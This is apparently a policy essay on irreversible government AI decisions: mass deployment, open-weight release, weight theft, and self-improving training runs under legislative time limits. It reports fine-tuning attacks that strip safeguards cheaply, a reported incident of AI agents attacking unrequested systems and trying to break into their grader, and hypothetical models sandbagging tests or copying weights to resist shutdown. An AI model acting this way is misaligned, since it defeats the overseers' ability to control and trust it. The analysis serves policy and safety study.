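The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 suggests how hard it can be to stop using a model already in service. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department had thrown the company out "forever". Yet officials and executives said that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The two sides were in court over the label, so dependence may not be the whole explanation. But if a department finds it hard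 to drop a supplier its own head has denounced, a vote in Congress may not be enough to make it drop a system it wants to keep.

The order in which access returned in June fits the same pattern. Organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back while the public was still without Fable 5. Officials may simply have trusted these organisations more, but leaving them without the tool also carried the most risk.

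### Four kinds of use

How quickly these losses build up depends on who uses the model and for what. The figures below are rough estimates of the recoverable share, and each depends on an assumption explained after the table.

| Use | Day 2 | Day 20 | Day 60 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release to approved users | over 99% | 97% | 90% | Fair |
| Mass release | 97% | 67% | 40% | Fair on how it starts, weak on its speed |
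| Use inside the project, with power to change systems | 98% | 82% | 55% | Very weak |
| Gradual replacement of government staff | 99% | 95% | 84% | Weak |

The estimate for a limited release assumes that officials intend to widen access later, and that the first 60 days carry a tenth of the whole plan's harm, spread evenly. On those assumptions, most of the harm is still to come when the legislature votes. The main reason to accept this is that the operator knows every user and can contact them all, as OpenAI could with its 20 partners. That reason applies only while the release stays limited. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic went from offering its first Mythos model to a handful of organisations to launching a public version in less than three months. A 60-day clock that started with the first release, in April, would have run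 out at about the time of the public launch.

For a mass release, the table assumes that 60% of the harm comes from misuse, spread evenly over six months of service. The other 40% comes from competitors copying the model's abilities, which they finish doing after 30 days. MiniMax's switch within a day supports the assumption that copying starts at once, but the 30 days and the 60:40 split are guesses. On these assumptions, the share of harm that can still be prevented falls by about 1.7 percentage points a day in the first month, and drops below the 83% needed in the earlier example after ten days. The harm could also be far greater than in that example, which would make the limit stricter.

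In the worst kinds of misuse, such as one person obtaining the means to cause a mass killing, almost all of the harm may follow from a single conversation, whether on the first day of service or the fiftieth. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of dangerous behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief period of testing, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

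Use inside the project involves few people and gives outsiders no answers to copy. If the model only advises staff, the recoverable share should fall slowly, because a person has to act on each piece of advice. The risk is greater if the model can edit code, move files or change security settings. For that case, the table assumes a 1% chance each day of one irreversible event, such as a copy of the weights leaving the building, so the share after *t* days is 0.99 to the power *t*. No public data supports 1% over 0.1% or 5%. At 5%, less than half would remain after two weeks. Stripe's experience shows how much one system can alter in a day, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did more than a week of largely unsupervised genomics research. Internal use is also the easiest kind to hide from a legislature, so a time limit that starts only when the use is reported may never start.

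Replacing human staff is slower to do and slower to reverse. The estimate assumes that an agency cannot refill posts quickly and removes them evenly over a year, which leaves 84% of them on day 60. An agency that dismissed everyone in the first week would be much worse off, because it would have to recruit and train a new workforce while the AI system kept running. The Pentagon's continued use of Anthropic's models suggests that dependence can form even where people keep their jobs. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe has proposed that government use of AI should need Congress's consent. In military roles, the decline in posts also leaves out much of the harm, because nobody can reverse a strike that an AI system has ordered, however many officers are still available to take over. For most civilian work, the date of the dismissals matters more than the date the system goes into service. An agency that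 kept its old staff until the vote would pay twice for the same work for two months, but it could still return the work to them.

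## Releasing model weights

An operator that publishes a model's weights gives up all the controls that made the June shutdown possible. In an *open-weight release*, the operator posts the weights on a public site and can no longer see or refuse users' requests.

### A file with many copies

A model's weights are stored in a large but otherwise ordinary file. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a model with 594 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 594 gigabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and takes about 80 minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Anyone with a copy can make more, and each copy works as well as the original.

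*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for such files. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes open-weight models as having "no undo button".

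Licences do little to restore control over released weights. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway. After a release, a legislature can hope to limit the harm only if the model's safeguards hold or a later ban stops people from using their copies.

### Safeguards after release

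Someone running their own copy of a model can simply leave out the separate classifiers that guard a hosted one. The remaining safeguards are in the weights themselves, and users can weaken these by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models that users have altered to remove the safeguards, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, according to the same three authors' opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

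Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which already had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried dozens of settings, as a determined attacker would, and scored the altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied with harmful requests. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model too damaged to be useful poses less danger. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. Even fine-tuning on harmless material weakened the safeguards.

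The team then applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The most promising of the ready-made defended models cut the worst score by 0.12, but its score on the general test fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, but in a few trials on larger ones, a 70-billion-weight model did slightly worse than a smaller model from the same family.

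Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text on hazardous biology from a model's training data did not harm its general abilities. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues put the best result for other defences at several hundred steps when outside teams did the testing. This is a large improvement, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable data. A filtered model can also answer questions about hazardous biology if a user gives it the relevant paper to read.

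Maiwald and colleagues trained models that learn patterns in proteins, with and without data on viruses, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the models grew, those trained without the viral data improved only 36% as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored the lost ability for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

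The cost of recovery rose with model size. If it were proportional to size, recovery would cost about $26,000 for a model with a trillion weights. The real figure could be several times higher, because this is a long extrapolation from a different kind of model and the cost rose faster than proportionally between some of the sizes tested. That expense would deter someone acting on a whim, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

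Officials therefore need to judge a model by how it would behave without its safeguards. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes such a test on the company's earlier Inkling models. Staff trained versions that complied with harmful requests and measured what they could do in biology, chemistry and hacking. The results were comparable to those of models already public, so the company released the models. Few developers report doing this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of fine-tuning tests of this kind done before release.

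### What a later ban can reach

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a government can still ban a model after its weights are published. It can order Hugging Face to take the model down and tell Amazon, Google and Microsoft not to run it. This would affect many people, because a model the size of Inkling 2 Small needs several expensive chips, which most users rent. Ordinary businesses would have little reason to break the law to use one model when others are available.

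MacCarthy quotes Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, who argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material, although some criminals ignore those laws. This is a fair defence of having a ban, but it does not show that a ban would recover much of what has already spread. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. MacCarthy also accepts that US law cannot easily reach offshore companies and data centres, and proposes cooperation with China to close that gap.

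The share of the harm that a later ban can prevent depends on which users cause it. Suppose some of the harm comes from people who keep their own copies from the first day, and a ban stops none of them. Suppose also that other users cause the rest at a steady rate over a year, and the ban stops all of them on the day of the vote.

| Harm from people who keep their own copies | Recoverable share, vote on day 2 | Recoverable share, vote on day 60 |
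|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% |
| 80% | 20% | 17% |

None of these figures reaches the 83% that the earlier example required for officials to act first. Voting 58 days sooner adds at most 13 percentage points, because no vote can undo the harm in the left-hand column. The top row may be about right for spam or petty fraud. The bottom row is more plausible for an attack meant to kill large numbers of people, since anyone planning one is unlikely to delete a file because it has become illegal.

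### The case for publishing

Open weights have benefits, some of which come from the same loss of control. Researchers outside the large companies can study the model directly. Thinking Machines points out that these researchers learned how shallow refusal training is, and how easily users can get round it, only because they had open weights to examine. Open weights also help defenders. The winning team in a US military research agency's AI hacking contest had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

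The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but found little research on open-weight models. In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, noted that restrictions could drive investment and talent abroad. The risks would also remain if other countries kept publishing similar models.

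The argument about power applies especially to a national AGI project. A government with the only copies of the most capable AI system would have a large advantage over its courts, its opposition and its citizens. If it published the weights, no later government could take them back. If people had had their own copies of Fable 5, they could have kept using it through the suspension in June 2026. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to publish for someone who fears concentrated power more than misuse.

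This is a serious argument for publishing some models, but not for publishing them before asking the legislature. A legislature can weigh misuse against concentrated power before the release as well as after it, but its decision only makes a difference beforehand. The harm from delay, *D*, is also usually small. Few emergencies would require officials to give a model to the whole world within hours. If a cyberattack were spreading, they could offer hosted access to the people fighting it. Defenders whose machines are cut off from the internet might need the model file itself, but officials could send it to them privately.

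### The lead over public models

Releasing a model's weights does less harm if people can already download an equally capable model. The harm *H* in the rule for acting first should therefore include only what the release adds.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in early 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in August (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026),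 and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Suppose that publishing a model a year ahead of every public one would do 100 units of harm, all of it irreversible, and that a shorter lead would do proportionately less. With a 30% chance that the legislature would refuse and a loss of 5 from delay, as before, officials could publish before the legislature approves only if the lead were under about 61 days. The expected loss from publishing first would be 7.6 for a model 93 days ahead and 16 at the six-and-a-half-month gap in cybersecurity.

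A national AGI project would probably have a longer lead, since its purpose is to be ahead of everyone. Raschka compares only publicly available models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A project could publish an old or small model that adds almost nothing to what is already public, and such a release would hardly need a vote.

But when developers judge a model's danger by comparing it with existing models, each release changes the standard for the next. OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than other models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues call this standard a moving target. Each release could add a little danger, and the total could become large without anyone having approved it. A legislature could guard against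 this by also setting a fixed limit on what published models can do.

### Slower routes to publication

The NTIA paper set out three broad policies in 2024: restrict the publication of weights, monitor the risks and build the capacity to respond, or accept and even promote openness. Monitoring lets a government avoid unnecessary restrictions, but what it learns from one release can mostly improve only its decision about the next. The options for restriction included requiring developers to widen access in stages and requiring an agency's approval before release. Some people who commented to the NTIA objected that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech. That could be a problem for a law that binds private companies, but much less of one if Congress is telling a government laboratory what to do with its own files.

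Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in stages. A small group first gets access to a hosted model, and then the public does, with the company monitoring for misuse. Customers can also fine-tune the model on the company's machines without receiving the weights. Selected safety researchers may examine the weights under controlled conditions. The company publishes the weights last, and only if the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, so it has an interest in recommending the fine-tuning stage, but the order makes sense because the operator can still revoke access while the model is hosted. The company has not yet said what evidence should be enough to move from one stage to the next.

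The company followed a short version of this plan with Inkling 2 Small. On 5 November 2026 it offered the model as a hosted service and said it planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety tests were complete. A week may be enough for a model that trails the best public ones, but a model far ahead of them would need longer because testers would be looking for dangers nobody had seen before. Hosted use would reveal some of these dangers, but people with the worst intentions might stay away until the monitoring ended. Testers would therefore also need to work on a version without safeguards.

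For weight releases, a *hold* (a fixed waiting period before an act may begin) has a second advantage, because the model's lead shrinks during the wait if other developers keep publishing better models. In the example above, the model with a 93-day lead would drop below the 61-day limit after about 33 days. The public would still get the model, a month later.

Officials could also give the file only to people they had vetted. Özcan and colleagues compare this to UK Biobank and dbGaP, two medical databases that release sensitive data to approved researchers. But one leak has the same result as publication. If 50 institutions each had a 1% chance of losing their copy, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. With five institutions, it would be about 5%. Özcan and colleagues also suggest letting researchers work with the model in a closed environment, or sandbox, which avoids handing out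 copies.

Technical half-measures also exist, but Casper and colleagues find them immature. An operator can give users part of the model and keep the rest on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part. Encryption that lets people run a model without being able to read its weights is practical only for models thousands of times smaller than Inkling 2 Small.

US policy in 2026 moved away from reviewing open-weight releases. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities before release. The White House did not plan to publish the text, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, citing Axios, describes it as covering only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. Tech Brew suggests that open-weight models were left out because users can remove their safeguards, which would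 make a safety review rather pointless, and because the administration wants more American open-weight models to compete with China's.

The first reason is weak. Removing a model's safeguards does not remove its hacking abilities, which the framework is meant to test. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, and MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing that model from the same tests. If the report of the exclusion is accurate, the government reviews releases that a company could reverse but not those it could not. The second reason is a legitimate policy aim, but a review before publication need not prevent it. Most American open-weight models trail the best closed ones and could pass review quickly.

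### Theft

Theft of the weights has much the same effect as a release, but no official decides on it. A legislature therefore has no act to approve or refuse, and a withdrawal clock may never start, because the project may not know about the theft. The harm also differs from that of publication, because a foreign intelligence service would probably keep the model secret and run it on its own government's computers. Researchers and defenders elsewhere would gain nothing, and a ban on public hosts would not remove the stolen copy.

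The risk of theft grows even if officials do nothing. A hypothetical 2% chance each month would add up to more than a fifth over a year. Legislators should intervene before the project has weights worth stealing. They could forbid the project to train or store a model above a certain level of ability until independent testers had tried to take the weights and failed.

Such an approval could cover how many copies of the weights exist, who can access them and how fast data can leave the building. At one megabit a second, sending out 594 gigabytes would take 55 days, which would give security staff time to notice. A slow connection would not stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive, so the testers would have to try that too. These checks take time and money, but a project can do most of them before an emergency, when delay does the least harm.

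### Transfer to an ally

Once the project gives the weights to an allied government, the ally controls most of what happens next. The chance of theft depends on the ally's security, and its laws determine who may use the model. A later government there may have different aims. The project can ask the ally to delete its copy but cannot confirm that no other copy exists, so the loss of control is irreparable in Sunstein's sense.

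An ally usually needs the model's capabilities, which hosted access provides while letting the project cut off access later. The ally may object to that control, since the June order against Anthropic also applied to citizens of allied countries. As a compromise, the project could put the weights on machines in the ally's territory that the project's staff operate and can wipe. Hardware locking, which makes a model run only on approved machines, might provide the same control without the staff, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether it would be practical.

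If the ally insists on having the file, the project's legislature would need to examine the ally's security before the transfer, as it would the project's own. Even with good security, each new site adds to the risk of theft. If every site had a 2% chance of theft each month, giving copies to three allies, for four sites in total, would raise the chance of at least one theft within a year from about 20% to more than 60%.

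## Starting a training run in which AI improves AI

Even a project that keeps its weights in-house can do something hard to undo by setting its AI systems to work on building better ones. In a *self-improving training run*, AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term *recursive self-improvement* only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. It adds that AI has not reached that point and that doing so is not inevitable. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

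AI already routinely does part of the work of improving AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing self-improvement as "a broad spectrum of activities". At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no person involved or able to follow the work. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) places the industry in between, at a stage where AI does most of the work and people supervise.

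### The loop and where to interrupt it

One turn of the loop has four steps. A model studies earlier results, proposes experiments, writes the code and runs small trials. The project then trains a new model using the changes that worked. Staff test the new model, then give it the research job, so the next turn begins with a model that is better at research. Officials can interrupt any of these steps, but the later they do so, the more completed work remains afterwards.

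| Step | How to halt it | What remains after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Take away the research model's computers | Every result that staff have seen |
| Training the successor | Stop the run and delete its *checkpoints*, the copies of the weights saved along the way | The method for training it |
| Testing the successor | End the tests and delete the model | Anything the model did outside the test |
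| Handing over the research | Give the work back to the older model | The new model's discoveries, its code and its changes to the project's own systems |

Deleting a model does not erase what people learned by building it. Suppose a run produces a method for training equally good models with a quarter of the computing. If the legislature then refuses approval and the project deletes everything, anyone who remembers the method can still rebuild the model with a quarter of the original computing. Staff who change employers can take the method with them.

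A rival government that hears about the run may speed up its own before the legislature acts. It has little reason to slow down when the legislature ends the run, since it cannot check that the project deleted the model.

Using a model inside the project leaves the most behind because, as with Stripe's code, the changes it made would remain after it was shut down. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its own models did much of the finding. If a legislature later distrusted a model that had done this kind of work, the changes that needed rechecking would be in the systems that keep the project secure.

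### Sixty days of growth

A withdrawal clock suits an act that stays roughly the same size while legislators debate it, but a self-improving run may grow in that time. The table shows how much a project's capability would grow by each deadline in the War Powers debate if it doubled at a steady rate. The doubling times are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Doubling time | Day 2 | Day 7 | Day 20 | Day 60 |
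|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.02 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 30 days | 1.05 times | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 10 days | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 4 times | 64 times |

"Capability" here means any measure that can double, such as how efficiently a model uses computing power. The danger may depend on crossing a threshold, so a model that is 64 times as efficient is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous. If a model became able to escape its controls at four times the starting capability, it would reach that point on day 180 at the slowest of these speeds, on day 60 at the middle one and on day 20 at the fastest. A 60-day clock would expire four months before that point at the slowest speed and 40 days after it at the fastest.

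The run might also speed up, but over a single 60-day period that matters less than the starting speed. If the first doubling took 30 days and each later one took 20% less time than the last, capability would grow about 5 times by day 60. If each took 20% longer, it would grow about 3.6 times. Legislators would mainly need to know which row of the table applied when the run started.

The report that starts the clock may also be out of date when the legislature votes. The president's 48-hour report describes forces that will be much the same by then, but a report on a self-improving run describes a model that the project may have replaced. The legislature would then be voting on a system that nobody had described to it. New tests would help, but the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*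 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

### How fast the loop turns now

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of a model's skill at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data, and gave each attempt 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second model wrote and ran the code in every attempt. They compared the model with the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts working under the same conditions.

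Jaffe and Sherburn scored models by how much computing they needed to reach a given result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. At the recent rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in 60 days, as in the top row of the table. The confidence interval for the doubling time gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.2 for that factor.

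The quality of the final results, however, has doubled only every 14.6 months, or grown about 10% every 60 days, and that pace has not increased. Newer models reach an expert's score much sooner but do not exceed it by a correspondingly larger margin. Both trends compare separate models released months apart, so neither shows how capability would change within one continuous run.

A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying the company's whole research process. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies'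 models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive research labour would have to be for AI progress to double in pace. Overall capability comes from better methods and from larger training runs. If better methods cause all the acceleration, they must be arriving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times after allowing for uncertainty. Finding them takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour productivity, so labour must be about four to nine times as productive. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra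 raises the estimate to roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

That calculation can also be used to argue that the loop will be slow. If a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of research, experiments are already limiting researchers' progress. O'Shei (2026) makes this case in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*. Engineers with AI help can write and debug an experiment in hours, but they still need time on a cluster, electricity and clean data to find out whether the idea works. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with more productive researchers would also buy them more computers. Allowing for those purchases brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

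Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

**labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45**

With computing held fixed, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. By the same formula, officials could slow the loop by cutting research computing, though less than they might hope. A 90% cut would still leave progress at about 35% of its former speed.

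Computing power does limit AI research, but models are also learning to get more out of each experiment, and a researcher who needs half as many chip-hours per experiment can run twice as many on the same chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

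TasteVal gives sceptics more specific evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no idea without precedent in the published literature. The human experts produced none either, so this may reflect the limit of 40 chip-hours more than a weakness of AI. Other limits are harder to dismiss. The problems had quick, reliable scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although the sample was too small for statistical significance. Unlike the best human researchers, one leading model also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck.

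Some researchers distrust the whole subject. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who says that AI companies are jumping on the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train", and points out that Anthropic called for a pause days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. METR's investigation partly addresses these doubts because outsiders saw the internal data, but Anthropic still decided what they could publish.

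On present evidence, the 90-day row is a reasonable guess, but no measurement supports the 10-day row. A 60-day clock might work for a run that started today. But a national AGI project would be trying to make the loop faster, and the clock would become less suitable as the project succeeded.

### Could a run become impossible to stop?

Switching off a data centre stops the computation inside it, but people who worry about unstoppable runs are concerned about what an AI system might do beforehand. An automated research project gives its models access to code, computers and perhaps the tools that monitor them. A model with goals that a shutdown would frustrate would have a reason to prevent one. It might deliberately do badly on tests so that its overseers underestimated it, copy its weights to outside machines, or train its successor to share its goals. Because people would be relying on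 older models to check newer ones, a fault missed in one round of checks could affect every later round.

According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months on the present course. He wants a pause until security and *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) are in much better shape.

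The most relevant evidence is a 2026 incident at OpenAI. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes a large group of AI agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, during a test of hacking ability. The agents also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. During training, though, developers use such grades to adjust a model's weights, so a model that tampered with its grader there would influence how its own weights changed.

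People also took a troublingly long time to notice. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an article on Mowshowitz's blog, reports that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. An off switch is of little use if officials do not know they need it. Amodei says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he expects that a more capable group with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.

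There are good reasons to think that early runs can be stopped. A leading model needs many expensive chips, which the project's staff control, and an escaped copy would have to find other chips without attracting attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jaffe and Sherburn had every TasteVal run audited and found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions, although they had designed the instructions and tests to discourage it.

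Later runs may not be as easy to stop. METR also thought it plausible that the same July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In the OpenAI incident, agents misbehaved and people failed to notice, but the incident doesn't show that agents can survive an attempt to shut them down. There is therefore only weak evidence that a run started now would be unstoppable, and hardly any evidence that a run will remain stoppable through several generations of models. The number of model generations that could pass before a legislature votes may matter more than the number of days.

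Officials could test part of this before the run starts by having the project practise a shutdown while outsiders time it and search for copies that are still running. A successful drill would show that the staff know how to stop a cooperative system, which is a minimum, but not that they could stop a system that had prepared for the drill.

People may also refuse to stop a run they could stop. If they believe a rival is a few weeks behind, and their newest model is their best yet, the instinct Breyer described in officials with half-built projects will be very strong.

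### Speed limits

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would slow the loop of AI improving AI without stopping it. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. This differs from the War Powers Resolution, which lets the executive act during a period of about the same length.

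Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). It can still use the model for safety and security work. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment.

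Two groups have estimated how much delay these measures would cause. One is the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and includes Lifland. The other is Gould and Bostock (2026), whose *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* estimates the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

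| Measure | Lifland's median estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| A wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks | 37 days |
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | None given |

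The effect in the bottom row is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks with the models they already have, and can use whatever they learn when the training starts. Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Lifland thinks the model underestimates the effect a little. Even so, the 14-day wait gains more time than the six-week delay if the company applies it throughout, because it recurs with every new model.

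A 60-day wait does not stop research either, because the project keeps using its last approved model. How much the wait slows progress depends on how fast AI was already improving. Suppose, for example, that the rate of improvement is proportional to the capability of the model doing the research, and that the wait keeps this model exactly 60 days behind the newest one.

| Doubling time without a wait | Growth in 60 days | Doubling time with a 60-day wait | Growth in 60 days |
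|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.6 times | 125 days | 1.4 times |
| 30 days | 4 times | 60 days | 2 times |
| 10 days | 64 times | 34 days | 3.4 times |

The wait slows a fast loop severely and a slow one only modestly, which is what a legislature should want if it does not know how fast the loop will go. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction under control. The real effect would probably be smaller than the table shows, because human researchers also contribute and would not have to wait.

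Critics want much more. Häggström calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. If AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level, six such waits would add only 84 days. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei himself hoped for "an extra year or two", which a 60-day wait would not provide. Lifland supports the wait but prefers a pause followed by an international agreement, because making superintelligence safe could take many years.

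These are fair criticisms of the wait as a way to postpone superintelligence. But a legislature also needs time to examine a particular model before the project builds on it, and sixty days may be enough for that even if they barely delay superintelligence.

Delay would reduce the project's lead. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead if China did not slow down as well. That is a serious loss to count in *D*, but it builds over months. A new training run also takes too long to help with an emergency that will be over in days, so officials would seldom have to start one before they could ask for approval.

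### Which step counts as the start

A rule about self-improving runs has to define the act that triggers it. The start of pretraining is the easiest step to see, because pretraining occupies a large cluster for a long time. It also comes before the dangerous model exists, but at that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so a legislature could judge only the project's plans and security. Developers also improve models a great deal after pretraining, and the small effect of Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that controlling this step alone would not slow the self-improvement loop much.

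A law could instead set a limit on measured ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that this would help but would be easy to game. For instance, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text poorly and so stay within the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure also misses advances made after pretraining.

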